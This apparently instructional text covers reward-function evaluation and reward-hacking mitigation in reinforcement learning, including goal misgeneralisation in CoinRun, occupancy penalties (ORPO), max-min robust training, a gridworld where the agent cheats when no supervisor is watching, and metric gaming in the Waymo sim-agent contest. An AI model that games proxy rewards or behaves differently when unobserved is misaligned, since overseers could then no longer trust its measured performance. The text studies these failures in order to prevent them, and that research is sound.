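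Their example is a self-driving car with a return of 10 for a successful trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A policy that succeeds 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time has an average return of 4, so the reward function ranks it above staying parked. Suppose a person ranks staying parked above that policy but agrees with the rest of the ranking. The person and the reward function then agree on five of the six pairs, and the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. Setting the return for a crash below −90 would raise the coefficient to 1.

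In a study by Muslimani and colleagues, 11 reinforcement learning practitioners chose reward functions that trained good policies 41% more often when they had the coefficient than when they saw only the reward functions. Nine of the 11 preferred having it. The sample is small, though the paper reports that the results were statistically significant.

The coefficient covers only the comparisons that people make. If the shopping robot's user ranked apricots above both plums and durians, but nobody asked the user to compare plums with durians, the robot's faulty reward function would get a perfect score of 1.

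### When the agent's reward is unknown

Many agents have no reward function available to compare. A behavioural clone learns only to predict an expert's actions, and a policy network trained by reinforcement learning does not contain a readable copy of its training reward. A tester could try to infer a reward function from the agent's behaviour, but if an agent always buys apricots, its purchases don't show whether it prefers plums to durians.

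In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) show that an agent's mistakes can provide this information. They study an observer who sees a learner's actions but not its rewards, and consider two kinds of learner. A no-regret learner may begin badly, but the average reward it misses per step shrinks to zero. The observer can do nearly as well as this learner by guessing that its latest action is the best one. But they prove that no method can guarantee recovering the rest of the reward function, and in the worst case the observer's total error grows in proportion to time.

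The other kind of learner keeps making mistakes in a predictable way. It chooses each action with probability proportional to $e^{\beta r}$, where $r$ is its current estimate of the action's reward and $\beta$ sets how strongly it favours better actions. As the learner's estimates improve, the observer can recover the rewards from how often the learner takes each action. With $\beta = 1$ and the true fruit rewards, this shopper would buy apricots 67% of the time, plums 24% and durians 9%. The logarithm of 24/9 is about 1, which is the difference in reward between plums and durians.

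The observer has to know $\beta$, because a shopper with rewards twice as large and half the $\beta$ would buy the same fruit. Real agents may also make other kinds of mistakes. An agent that buys a durian because it misread the label would appear to like durians more than it does.

### When the reward is right and the agent is wrong

A correct reward function does not guarantee a good agent, because training can fail. Wulfe and colleagues trained policies on six reward functions in the Bouncing Balls environment. The true reward produced the lowest return, 9.6, while the others produced between 10.8 and 12.2. Most of the others were shaped or trained to imitate a shaped reward, which probably made them easier to learn from. Ranking the six functions by their distance from the true reward would have put the one with the lowest return first. In the first version of their paper, Gleave and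 colleagues also warned that trained policies often fail on inputs designed to mislead them, even if the reward is correct, and recommended testing the policy as well as the reward.

Training can also appear to succeed while the agent learns the wrong goal, a failure called goal misgeneralisation. In the video game CoinRun, a character runs and jumps through a level to collect a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2022) describes an agent trained on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the coin was placed elsewhere, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level. It could still avoid obstacles and enemies, but it had learned to go to the end of the level instead of to the coin.

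The training reward was for collecting the coin, which is what the designers wanted, so its distance from the true reward is zero. The agent also behaved correctly in training, since an agent that wants the coin and one that wants to reach the end both run to the right. Its occupancy on those levels would therefore differ little from a trusted player's. On levels where the coin is somewhere else, the trusted player stops at the coin and the agent often doesn't, so their occupancies differ. The distance between the reward functions is still zero, because the fault is in what the agent learned from the reward.

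The shopping robot could fail in the same way. Suppose its reward function is correct, but the shop has always kept apricots in the leftmost basket and the robot has learned to buy whatever is there. EPIC, DARD and STARC would not detect this, however many transitions they covered. If the shop then put durians in that basket, the robot's purchases on the first day would reveal the error.

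## Keeping an agent close to a trusted agent's occupancy

A designer can use both reward and occupancy during training. The agent receives a proxy reward minus a penalty that grows with the distance between its occupancy and that of a trusted reference policy. The proxy reward encourages the agent to improve on the reference, while the penalty discourages it from visiting states the reference rarely visits, where the proxy is most likely to be wrong. Laidlaw and colleagues worked out when this combination protects the true reward, which can't be computed during training.

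### A proxy that is right about ordinary behaviour

One example is a simulated highway junction, where a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. The designer wants short commutes but uses the average speed of all cars as a proxy. This is reasonable for normal driving, where faster traffic means shorter commutes. But a self-driving car trained only on average speed learns to stop on the on-ramp and stay there. Highway traffic no longer has to slow down for merging cars, so the average speed rises, but the cars stuck on the ramp never arrive.

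Human drivers hardly ever park on an on-ramp, so the proxy's error there has almost no effect on its correlation with commute time in ordinary traffic. Laidlaw and colleagues use this kind of correlation to define reward hacking. A reward function is a correlated proxy if its correlation $r$ with the true reward is positive over the state-action pairs the reference policy visits, weighted by how often it visits them. Reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on such a proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy.

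The definition excludes rewards that were never reasonable proxies, such as the true reward multiplied by −1. It also doesn't count an agent as hacking if it improves on the reference only slightly. The proxy can be wrong by any amount in states the reference never visits. A reward function learned from human ratings qualifies as a proxy if it is accurate enough on the reference's behaviour. If its mean squared error there is at most 40% of the true reward's variance, its correlation with the true reward is at least 0.6.

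Laidlaw and colleagues' correlation $r$ is calculated without removing potential shaping, so adding harmless shaping to a good proxy can lower its $r$. The reward distance EPIC is also based on a correlation, but it removes potential shaping first.

### A lower bound on the true improvement

Suppose we rescale both reward functions so that each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 over the reference's visits. Let $\tilde G$ be the agent's gain over the reference in average proxy reward on this scale, and $G$ its gain in average true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

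$$G \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\Big(\tilde G - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\Big),$$

where $\chi^2$ is the chi-squared divergence of the agent's state-action occupancy from the reference's. The proof has three steps:

1. Subtract $r$ times the true reward from the proxy. What remains is the part of the proxy that the true reward does not explain. Over the reference's visits, it has a mean of 0 and a variance of $1-r^2$.
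2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving from the reference's occupancy to the agent's can change the average of this remainder by at most $\sqrt{(1-r^2)\chi^2}$.
3. The proxy gain equals $rG$ plus the change in the remainder. Subtract the largest possible change and divide by $r$.

Suppose the correlation is 0.6 and the agent's proxy gain is 1.2. If the chi-squared divergence from the reference is 2, the true gain is at least $(1.2 - 0.8\sqrt{2})/0.6$, or about 0.11 standard deviations. If the agent gets the same proxy gain at a divergence of 4, the bound falls to $(1.2 - 0.8\sqrt{4})/0.6$, or about −0.67. The agent may still be better than the reference, but the bound no longer guarantees it.

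The proxy gain can be at most $\sqrt{\chi^2}$, and the bound guarantees an improvement only if the gain is more than $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ times that maximum. This means over 80% of the maximum when the correlation is 0.6, and over 95% when it is 0.3. The largest improvement the bound can guarantee rises with the correlation, even though the bound divides by $r$. At a divergence of 2, the largest guaranteed improvement is 0.22 for a correlation of 0.3, 0.47 for 0.6 and 0.89 for 0.9.

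The bound also requires that the agent visit only state-action pairs that the reference visits. Even then, Laidlaw and colleagues show that for any correlation below 1, there are tasks where some policy improves both the proxy and the true reward but no policy makes the bound positive. On these tasks, an agent that maximised the bound exactly would do no worse than the reference, but the bound would not guarantee any improvement.

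### Small changes in action

Designers more often penalise differences between the agents' actions, averaged over the states the new agent visits, because they can easily read the action probabilities from the two policies. But Laidlaw and colleagues prove that no such penalty based on an f-divergence can guarantee an improvement in every task, whatever its weight.

In a simplified version of their counterexample, an agent starts in a safe room and at each step may leave for a harmful room, where it stays for good. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reference policy that leaves with a probability of 1% per step spends about half of its discounted time in the safe room. If a new agent leaves with a probability of 2%, that share falls to about a third. The KL divergence between the two agents' actions averages only 0.0013 per step, but the KL divergence between their state occupancies is 0.057,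 over 40 times as large. If the proxy reward for the harmful room is too high, a penalty on actions may be too weak to prevent this shift. The proxy can still correlate positively with the true reward if it is right often enough elsewhere.

Something similar happened in a simulation of a patient with type 1 diabetes. The agent controlled the insulin dose, and the proxy gave too much weight to the cost of insulin. One agent's doses were close to the reference's but usually slightly smaller. These differences added up, and the patient's glucose was typically far outside the healthy range.

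### Training with the penalty

Laidlaw and colleagues' algorithm, Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization or ORPO, maximises the proxy return minus $\lambda\sqrt{\chi^2}$. The bound sets the weight $\lambda$ at $\sigma\sqrt{1-r^2}$, where $\sigma$ is the proxy's standard deviation over the reference's visits. As in GAIL, a discriminator estimates the divergence. Each round of training has five steps:

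1. Run the current agent and the reference, and record their state-action pairs.
2. Train the discriminator to tell the two sets of pairs apart. With perfect training, its output $d(s,a)$ is the logarithm of the agent's occupancy divided by the reference's.
3. Estimate $\chi^2$ as the average of $e^{d}-1$ over the agent's pairs.
4. Subtract $\lambda(e^{d}-1)/\sqrt{\chi^2}$ from the proxy reward of each pair.
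5. Improve the policy with PPO, using the adjusted rewards.

In the two-room building from earlier sections, suppose agent B is the reference and agent A is the learner. If we leave out the start state, A spends 90% of its time in room L and 10% in room R, while B spends half its time in each. This makes $e^{d}-1$ equal to 0.8 in L and −0.8 in R, and $\chi^2$ equal to $0.9\times 0.8 - 0.1\times 0.8 = 0.64$. With $\lambda = 1$, A loses $0.8/\sqrt{0.64} = 1$ for each step in L and gains 1 for each step in R, so its occupancy moves back towards B's unless the proxy favours L strongly enough.

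ORPO can also use KL, with a penalty of $\lambda d$. If an agent visits a state 1,000 times as often as the reference does, the KL penalty there is $6.9\lambda$, while $e^d-1$ is 999. Laidlaw and colleagues prefer chi-squared because $e^d-1$ rises so steeply, but this also makes training unstable. They limit how much the penalty can change any single reward, and they leave out the most extreme 1% of values at each end when estimating $\chi^2$. Without the limit, training broke down with numerical errors, but making the limit ten times larger or smaller had little effect.

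### Five tests

Besides the highway junction and the insulin controller, Laidlaw and colleagues used three other tasks. In one, the agent sets lockdown rules in a simulated pandemic, and the proxy omits the political damage the rules cause. In another, a robot waters tomatoes in a small gridworld, where standing in a sprinkler makes every tomato look watered. In the third, a language model is trained on the ratings of a small reward model, and a larger reward model stands in for the true reward.

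The references for traffic, insulin and the pandemic are behavioural clones. The traffic reference copies a standard model of human driving, the insulin reference copies a controller tuned by the simulator's designers, and the pandemic reference copies a mixture of handwritten and real government policies. The gridworld's reference is an agent trained on the true reward, with a 10% chance of acting at random. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, using chi-squared penalties at the best weight for each. Traffic and glucose rewards are in thousands, and higher is better throughout.

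| Task | Reference | No penalty | Penalty on actions | Penalty on states | Penalty on states and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −2.18 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −10.68 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −74.8 | −54.7 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.24 | 9.07 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
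| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | – | – | – |

Without a penalty, the agent did worse than the reference on every task. The penalty on actions prevented the worst outcomes, but it left the glucose controller slightly worse than the reference. The penalty on states and actions produced about 86% of the improvement from training on the true reward for glucose, and about 84% for traffic. For the language model, penalising actions and penalising occupancy are equivalent.

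Occupancy penalties did not always do better than action penalties. In traffic, the chi-squared penalty on states alone barely improved on the reference and did worse than either penalty on actions. With KL on states alone, the median traffic result was −1.34, but the standard deviation between runs was 22.6 because some agents still hacked the proxy. Chi-squared was not always better than KL. In the pandemic environment, the best result with a penalty was −10.24, from KL on states alone, and its improvement over the reference was only about a fifth of the improvement from training on the true reward.

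### How heavy the penalty should be

Laidlaw and colleagues chose the best weight for each penalty using the true reward, which a designer could not do in practice. They also report results for every weight they tried. The table shows the results for the chi-squared penalty on states and actions, with each weight given as a multiple of $\sigma$.

| Weight | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Tomatoes |
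|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.85 | −12.20 | −113 | 7.99 |
| 0.5 | −1.38 | −12.34 | −51 | 8.61 |
| 0.2 | −1.15 | −12.18 | −48 | 9.17 |
| 0.1 | −1.35 | −12.02 | −55 | 9.16 |
| 0.05 | −54.35 | −11.65 | −93 | 9.04 |
| 0.02 | −58.21 | −11.17 | −127 | 0.60 |
| 0.01 | −59.11 | −27.16 | −164 | 0.53 |
| Reference | −2.28 | −12.26 | −73 | 5.86 |

A weight of 0.1 or 0.2 gave a better median than the reference on all four tasks, although in the pandemic task the margin was smaller than the variation between runs. This is encouraging for a designer who has to pick a weight without knowing the true reward. But the results can get much worse just below the best weight. In the pandemic task, the best weight was 0.02, and halving it lowered the result to −27.16. In the traffic task, a weight of 0.1 gave a good median but a standard deviation of about 30, so at least one of the five agents must have done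 very badly.

In the glucose environment, the agents trained with a weight of 1 started as copies of the reference and ended at −113, compared with −73 for the reference. According to the bound, this weight is high enough for any positive correlation, so an agent that maximised ORPO's objective exactly could not do worse than the reference. Either the training or the estimate of the divergence was therefore not good enough, though Laidlaw and colleagues checked the discriminator on one glucose policy and found that it approximated the true ratio of occupancies well.

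### Training against the worst correlated reward

ORPO's bound does not use all the available information. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider every reward function that has correlation $r$ with the proxy over the reference's visits. An imaginary adversary picks whichever of these is worst for the agent, and the agent is trained to do as well as possible against that choice. They solve the adversary's problem exactly. On the same rescaled units as before, the agent's gain under the worst reward is

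$$r\,\tilde G - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-\tilde G^2}.$$

Subtracting $\tilde G^2$ removes the part of the agent's shift that follows the proxy directly, so the penalty counts only the rest of the divergence. In the earlier example, with a correlation of 0.6 and a proxy gain of 1.2, the guaranteed gain rises from 0.11 to 0.12 at a divergence of 2, and from −0.67 to −0.56 at a divergence of 4.

Because this is the exact worst case, no better bound is possible without more information about the true reward. The new formula guarantees larger improvements than Laidlaw and colleagues' bound, but it does not certify any additional policies. Both are positive in exactly the same cases, and both equal zero when $\tilde G = \sqrt{(1-r^2)\chi^2}$.

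The two objectives can still lead to different agents. Relative to the proxy gain, the penalty has a weight of $\sqrt{1-r^2}/r$ in the max-min objective and $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ in ORPO. At a correlation of $r = 0.9$, these weights are close, at 0.48 and 0.44. At $r = 0.3$, they are 3.2 and 0.95, so the max-min agent is penalized much more for moving away from the reference.

Liu and colleagues compared the methods on the same five tasks. The table gives the true return and the estimated return under the worst correlated reward. The worst-case figures are in standard deviations from the reference's average and leave out runs that reached state-action pairs the reference never visited.

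| Task | True, reference | True, ORPO | True, max-min | Worst case, ORPO | Worst case, max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | −12.0 | −12.8 | −11.0 | −5,310,000 | −63 |
| Glucose, thousands | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Tomatoes | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 | −1.51 | −1.37 |
| Language model | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 | −1.84 | −0.10 |

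Max-min training had a better worst case than ORPO on every task, and its agents earned more true reward than the reference on all five. But ORPO earned more true reward than max-min training on the traffic, tomato and language model tasks. Training for the worst case usually means doing less well when the reward is more favorable, and the true reward in these tasks was much more favorable than the one the adversary chose.

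All the worst-case figures are negative, which is a more serious problem. The reference scores zero under every reward in the adversary's set, so an agent that copied it would have a better worst case than any agent in the table. Max-min training is meant to find the policy with the best worst case, which can't be below zero. The trained agents therefore fell short of the optimum, and each does worse than the reference under some correlated reward. The exact sizes of the largest figures mean little, since they come from raising $e$ to the power of a discriminator's output.

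Narrowing the set of possible rewards helps. In a second version of the method, the true reward must be a weighted sum of known features with no negative weights, much like the rewards Abbeel and Ng assumed. When the adversary could use only the proxy's features, agents trained this way had positive worst-case results: 0.20 in traffic and 0.65 in the pandemic. When Liu and colleagues used the true reward's features instead, including one missing from the proxy, the figures fell to −0.12 and −0.17. The adversary's weights can also help a designer find weaknesses in the proxy. In traffic, the adversary usually put most of the weight on the distance between cars.

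Liu and colleagues also scored agents on 1,000 randomly drawn rewards of this kind at each of several correlations. On both the traffic and pandemic tasks, the max-min agent had the highest average score and the least variation over a wide range of correlations. These results are stronger evidence for the method than the worst-case figures, because a designer is more likely to face a typical reward from the set than the single worst one.

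### Choosing the correlation

Both methods need a value for $r$, and calculating it requires the true reward. Liu and colleagues trained agents with nine values of $r$, from 0.1 to 0.9. The table shows how many of the nine produced an agent with a higher true return than the reference.

| Task | ORPO | Max-min |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 7 | 2 |
| Pandemic | 2 | 3 |
| Glucose | 6 | 3 |
| Tomatoes | 0 | 5 |

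Max-min agents could do badly when $r$ was set to the wrong value. In the pandemic task, values of 0.4 and below gave returns between −16 and −19, compared with −12 for the reference. However, Liu and colleagues chose $r$ for their main results using the worst-case return, which does not require the true reward, and the resulting agents beat the reference on every task.

The comparison puts ORPO at a disadvantage because the formula for its weight turns correlations from 0.1 to 0.9 into weights from $0.99\sigma$ down to $0.44\sigma$, which excludes the lighter weights at which Laidlaw and colleagues got their best results. This exclusion doesn't explain the tomato results, though. At weights between $0.5\sigma$ and $\sigma$, Laidlaw and colleagues' agents scored about 8 to 8.6, while Liu and colleagues' ORPO agents all scored below 1, so some other difference between the two groups' set-ups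 must matter more than the weight.

A designer could estimate the correlation by asking people to score a sample of the reference's state-action pairs, as Liu and colleagues suggest. Suppose 100 independent scores have a correlation of 0.6 with the proxy. The 95% confidence interval then runs from about 0.46 to 0.71. If the true correlation were 0.46, the agent with a proxy gain of 1.2 and a divergence of 2 would no longer be guaranteed to improve. More scores would narrow the interval, but they would still cover only state-action pairs that the reference visits.

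### Places the reference never visits

If the reference agent never parks on the on-ramp, the correlation between the proxy and the true reward is the same whether the true reward for parking there is −1 or minus a billion. The adversary in the max-min problem can therefore make the reward in such states arbitrarily low, and no bound based on the correlation can limit the resulting loss. Both methods guarantee an improvement only for agents that never enter these states.

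In theory, the penalty should keep the agent away from state-action pairs that the trusted agent never visits, because visiting them would make the chi-squared divergence infinite. In practice, a discriminator estimates the divergence, and if the estimate is finite, so is the penalty. Liu and colleagues found that ORPO's discriminator got too little training in each round. In the traffic environment, about one in 2,600 of the ORPO agent's discounted steps was a state-action pair missing from the trusted agent's recordings. If the reward for each of those steps were 10,000 standard deviations below average, the agent's average reward would fall by 3.8 standard deviations.

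More training for the discriminator halved this share, and the max-min agent had no such steps in the recorded runs. But the extra training also lowered ORPO's true return in the traffic task from −666 to −799, perhaps because some of the unfamiliar behaviour had been useful. In the pandemic and glucose tasks, the discriminator found no unfamiliar steps for any agent, though Liu and colleagues warn that it may have missed them.

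The tomato gridworld is small enough to list the unfamiliar state-action pairs. The max-min agent spent 0.001% of its time on them, and an ORPO agent with the better-trained discriminator spent 0.003%. Since the ORPO agent did slightly better everywhere else, the max-min agent has the better worst case only if the lowest reward for an unfamiliar pair is more than about 13,000 standard deviations below average. Which agent is safer depends on how bad the worst outcome could be, as with the harmful act that happens once in 10,000 episodes.

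### When improvement looks like harm

A penalty on distance applies to good changes as well as bad ones. If agent B is the reference in the two-room building, an agent that always goes left and an agent that always goes right both have a chi-squared divergence of 0.90 from it. If room L is safe and room R is dangerous, the first agent is much better than B and the second is much worse. Both receive the same penalty, so only the proxy reward can favor one over the other, and a penalty heavy enough to override a faulty proxy may also override a correct one.

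Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, tested how often this happens in four gridworlds:

- **Box Moving:** The agent should push a box upwards, but a cell at the bottom pays a bonus each time the agent presses it. The agent can collect the bonus repeatedly by pushing the box down.
- **Absent Supervisor:** The shortest route to the goal crosses a forbidden cell. The agent loses reward for crossing it only when a supervisor is present, which is half the time.
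- **Tomato Watering:** Stepping into a bucket makes every tomato look watered.
- **Rocks and Diamonds:** The agent should push diamonds into a goal area and keep rocks out. Flipping a switch changes the observed reward for rocks from −1 to 10 per step, compared with 1 for diamonds.

In each gridworld, they trained three agents: a safe agent in a version without the opportunity to hack, a hacking agent on the faulty proxy reward, and an intended agent on the true reward. They scored each agent by its proxy return $J$ minus $\lambda$ times its distance $D$ from the safe agent, then asked whether any penalty weight $\lambda$ would give the intended agent the highest score.

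The safe agent's distance from itself is zero, so the intended agent beats it if $J_{\text{int}} - \lambda D_{\text{int}} > J_{\text{safe}}$. Rearranging gives an upper limit on the weight:

$$\lambda < \frac{J_{\text{int}} - J_{\text{safe}}}{D_{\text{int}}}.$$

The intended agent beats the hacking agent if $J_{\text{int}} - \lambda D_{\text{int}} > J_{\text{hack}} - \lambda D_{\text{hack}}$. If the hacking agent is further from the safe agent than the intended one is, this gives a lower limit:

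$$\lambda > \frac{J_{\text{hack}} - J_{\text{int}}}{D_{\text{hack}} - D_{\text{int}}}.$$

If the hacking agent is closer to the safe agent and also has a higher proxy return, no positive weight works, because raising the weight only increases the hacking agent's lead.

Suppose the proxy returns of the safe, intended and hacking agents are 10, 14 and 30, and that the intended and hacking agents are at distances 2 and 5 from the safe one. For the intended agent to score highest, the weight must be below $(14-10)/2 = 2$ and above $(30-14)/(5-2) \approx 5.3$, which is impossible. The table gives each agent's score at four weights.

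| Weight | Safe | Intended | Hacking | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 12 | 25 | Hacking |
| 3 | 10 | 8 | 15 | Hacking |
| 4 | 10 | 6 | 10 | Safe and hacking |
| 6 | 10 | 2 | 0 | Safe |

As the weight rises, the highest-scoring agent changes directly from the hacking agent to the safe one. The intended agent would score highest at some weight only if its proxy return were above 18, which is the value at distance 2 on a straight line from the safe agent's return at distance 0 to the hacking agent's return at distance 5. A higher proxy return from hacking makes this line steeper and raises the return the intended agent needs.

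Opryshko and colleagues repeated the test with ten sets of trained agents in each gridworld. The agents' networks estimate the value of each action, and the researchers turned these estimates into policies in two ways. A softmax policy can choose any action but is more likely to choose those with higher estimates. An epsilon-greedy policy acts at random 5% of the time and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimate. The table gives the share of the ten sets for which a suitable weight existed.

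| Policy and distance | Box Moving | Absent Supervisor | Tomato Watering | Rocks and Diamonds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, square root of chi-squared | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Softmax, KL | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Epsilon-greedy, square root of chi-squared | 60% | 40% | 30% | 0% |
| Epsilon-greedy, KL | 40% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

No weight worked in Rocks and Diamonds, where a rock gives ten times as much reward as a diamond once the switch is on. In Absent Supervisor, a suitable weight existed for every set of softmax policies. But the results for Box Moving and Absent Supervisor depended heavily on how the same networks were turned into policies, so the percentages reflect that choice as much as the tasks. Where a suitable weight existed for several sets of agents, that weight may have differed from set to set.

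The test scores three finished agents and does not train any with ORPO. Training could find a fourth policy that scores higher than all three, such as one that makes some of the intended improvements while staying closer to the safe agent. The test therefore shows that the penalty often cannot pick out the fully intended policy, but not that ORPO would hack the proxy or fail to improve.

Laidlaw and colleagues' tomato results suggest that the choice of reference matters a great deal. Their ORPO agent improved from 5.86 to 9.17 in a similar gridworld, but the reference had already learned from the true reward and acted at random only 10% of the time. To improve on it, an agent mostly had to stop making random mistakes, which would not take it far from the reference. Opryshko and colleagues' safe agent had learned in a different version of the environment, so the intended agent may have had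 to move further from it. A penalty on distance is most useful when the reference already does roughly the right thing, and less useful when the best behaviour is something the reference has never tried.

Opryshko and colleagues also promote a competing method. Their agent first learns to estimate rewards from data that contain no hacking. Whenever a new reward differs noticeably from the agent's estimate, the algorithm trains two temporary copies of the agent, one with the new experience and one without. If the copy trained with it scores lower according to the current estimates, the algorithm discards the experience. In the four gridworlds and three simulated robot tasks, the resulting agents did about as well as agents trained on the true reward.

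This method needs no reference policy, but it needs trustworthy data, and it took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long to train on the robot tasks. In Tomato Watering, it worked only because the researchers supplied an environment model whose predictions the bucket could not distort. A simpler approach, training on the initial reward estimates and never updating them, matched the results of training on the true reward in five of the seven tasks. Both approaches use trusted behaviour to learn a reward, not to measure how far an agent is from that behaviour, so the agent can move far from it without a penalty. They also depend on the learned reward being right. If it already gives a high value to a hack, comparing the two copies will not reveal the problem.

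## Scoring simulated drivers against recorded traffic

Companies test new self-driving software in simulated traffic, where the other road users should behave as people do. Cars replayed from recorded traffic keep to their old paths even when the self-driving car is in the way, and cars that follow simple rules give way too readily. *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) describes a public contest for better simulated drivers, run by the driverless-car company Waymo. It calls simulated drivers realistic if their behaviour has the same distribution as real drivers' behaviour. The contest therefore ranks entries by how well they match recordings, so nobody has to write a reward function for good driving.

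### From 32 futures to one score

Each test scene starts with a map and about one second of recorded movement for up to 128 vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians. The entrant simulates the next eight seconds 32 times. The organisers then compare these futures with the recording:

1. For every road user in every future, compute features such as speed, acceleration, and distance to the nearest road user at each of 80 time steps. Collisions and road departures get a single yes or no per future.
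2. Pool each road user's values for a feature across all futures and time steps, and sort them into bins.
3. For each recorded value, look up the share of simulated values in the same bin. The geometric mean of these shares is the likelihood of what the real road user did.
4. Take a weighted mean of the likelihoods for all the features, and average it over about 44,500 scenes.

When a feature is measured at every time step, the bins in step 2 hold the undiscounted occupancy distribution over that feature alone, such as the share of time a car spends at each speed.

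Suppose speed is divided into three bins, and the recorded car drove slowly for half of the eight seconds and at medium speed for the other half. The table gives the likelihood for three simulators.

| Simulator | Slow | Medium | Fast | Likelihood of the recording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | $\sqrt{0.2\times0.5} = 0.32$ |
| Q | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | $\sqrt{0.5\times0.5} = 0.50$ |
| R | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.006 |

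Simulator R never drives at medium speed, so its likelihood would be zero if the scoring did not add a count of 0.1 to every bin. Simulator Q matches the recorded shares exactly but still gets only 0.50. This is because

$$\ln(\text{likelihood}) = -\mathrm{KL}(\text{recorded}\,\|\,\text{simulated}) - H(\text{recorded}),$$

and no simulator can change the entropy $H$ of the recording. This is the forward KL, so it favours simulators that cover everything the real driver did. Montali and colleagues found that one model scored 11% better with 32 varied futures than with 32 copies of its most likely future.

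### How entries and real drivers score

In 2023, collisions and road departures each had twice the weight of each of the other seven features. The 2025 version added a feature for running red lights. *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (Pei, Shi and Shen, 2025) lists that version's weights as 25% each for collisions and road departures, 10% each for the distance to the nearest road user and the time to a collision, and 5% each for the other six features.

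The table shows scores under both versions, but scores from different versions are not comparable. The 2025 figures for constant speed and recorded driving come from *Controllable Sim Agents via Behavior Latents* (Lu, Zhu and Wang, 2026).

| Entry | 2023 version | 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| Constant speed and direction | 0.287 | 0.399 |
| Best entry in the papers on each version | 0.645 | 0.786 |
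| Recorded driving, copied 32 times | 0.722 | 0.833 |

Lu and colleagues credit the 0.833 to a 2024 paper that predates the red-light feature, so the score may not be exactly comparable. According to Waymo's *Challenges*, the company held no formal contest in 2026, but the leaderboards are still open. *AutoWorld* (2026) reports a score of 0.7865. Only 0.0044 separates the first and last of the eight leading methods that Pei and colleagues list.

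No real simulator can copy the recording, because it has no access to what happened. A simulator with exactly the right distribution of futures would score lower than a copy, by an unknown amount, so the leaders may be closer to the best achievable score than they appear in the table.

The copied recording would also be useless for testing a self-driving car, because its road users cannot react. The score doesn't detect this because entrants simulate the self-driving car themselves, and the organisers compare that car with the same recording. Montali and colleagues suggest testing entries with driving software that the entrant does not control. Until somebody does, a high score is evidence of realistic traffic only around a car that drives much like the recorded one, but the simulator is meant to test cars that drive differently.

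### Training on the score

Most entrants train their simulators to predict recorded movements and use the score only for evaluation. Pei and colleagues also trained on the score itself. They began with SMART, a small network that predicts each road user's next short movement, as a language model predicts the next word. They first trained it by imitation, then ran it on whole scenes and rewarded it when its score exceeded 0.77. A KL penalty kept its predictions close to those of the imitation-trained model. They finished with another round of imitation. The resulting model, SMART-R1, scored 0.7858, compared with 0.7846 for the same network trained by imitation alone. It ranked first on the leaderboard when they submitted it.

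The score describes a set of futures, but training needs a reward for each one. In *RLFTSim*, Ahmadi, Schofield and colleagues (2026) solve this by rescoring the set with one future left out at a time. Suppose a set of three futures scores 0.76 without the first, 0.78 without the second and 0.77 without the third. The average is 0.77, so the first future gets a reward of 0.01 because the set scores below average without it, the second gets −0.01, and the third gets zero. They compared this reward with two others on the full validation set, where the standard error of each score was about 0.0003.

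| Reward used in training | Score | Distance to closest future, metres |
|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 0.7804 | 1.302 |
| The score, leaving out one future at a time | 0.7830 | 1.315 |
| Closeness to the recorded paths | 0.7801 | 1.320 |
| Avoiding collisions and road departures | 0.7786 | 1.346 |

The last column is the average distance between the recorded path and the closest simulated one, which is not part of the score.

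No agent can game an exact distance between complete distributions, because that distance is zero only if the distributions are equal. But this score compares only some features of behaviour and relies on a single recording of each scene, so an agent could improve its score without becoming more realistic. This might have happened in Ahmadi and colleagues' simulator, whose simulated paths moved slightly further from the recorded ones as its score rose. For SMART-R1, however, the distance from the recorded paths fell from 1.307 to 1.289 metres on the test set.

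Neither experiment is a strong test of whether a simulator can game the score, because both groups used a KL penalty to keep the simulator close to its imitation-trained version. When Pei and colleagues made the penalty ten times weaker, the score on a small validation sample fell from 0.7740 to 0.7732. Three standard reinforcement learning algorithms also lowered the score they were training on, in one case from 0.7734 to 0.7611. These results suggest that the score is hard to optimise, but a stronger training method might exploit it. Ahmadi and colleagues call the score a proxy for realism and say that its apparent saturation may partly reflect flaws in the metric.

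Entrants can also raise their scores without improving the simulator. Lu and colleagues reached 0.7145 partly by applying best-of-128 selection after training. Some entrants in 2023 discarded futures that contained collisions. Montali and colleagues warn that this can remove collisions caused by the self-driving car and so make the software under test look safer than it is.

### Differences that the bins hide

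The score compares features one at a time. Suppose a real driver spends half the time going slowly near other cars and half going fast on an empty road. A simulated driver who does the reverse spends the same share of time at each speed and at each distance from other cars, so both features get the highest possible likelihood. The time-to-collision feature would catch some of this dangerous driving because it depends on both speed and distance. As with the features in imitation learning, the score detects only the combinations that its designers included.

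Like occupancy distributions, the bins discard the order of events. Montali and colleagues chose this so that a simulated driver could brake a second later than the real one without losing points. But a car that stops before crossing a junction has the same speeds as one that stops after crossing it.

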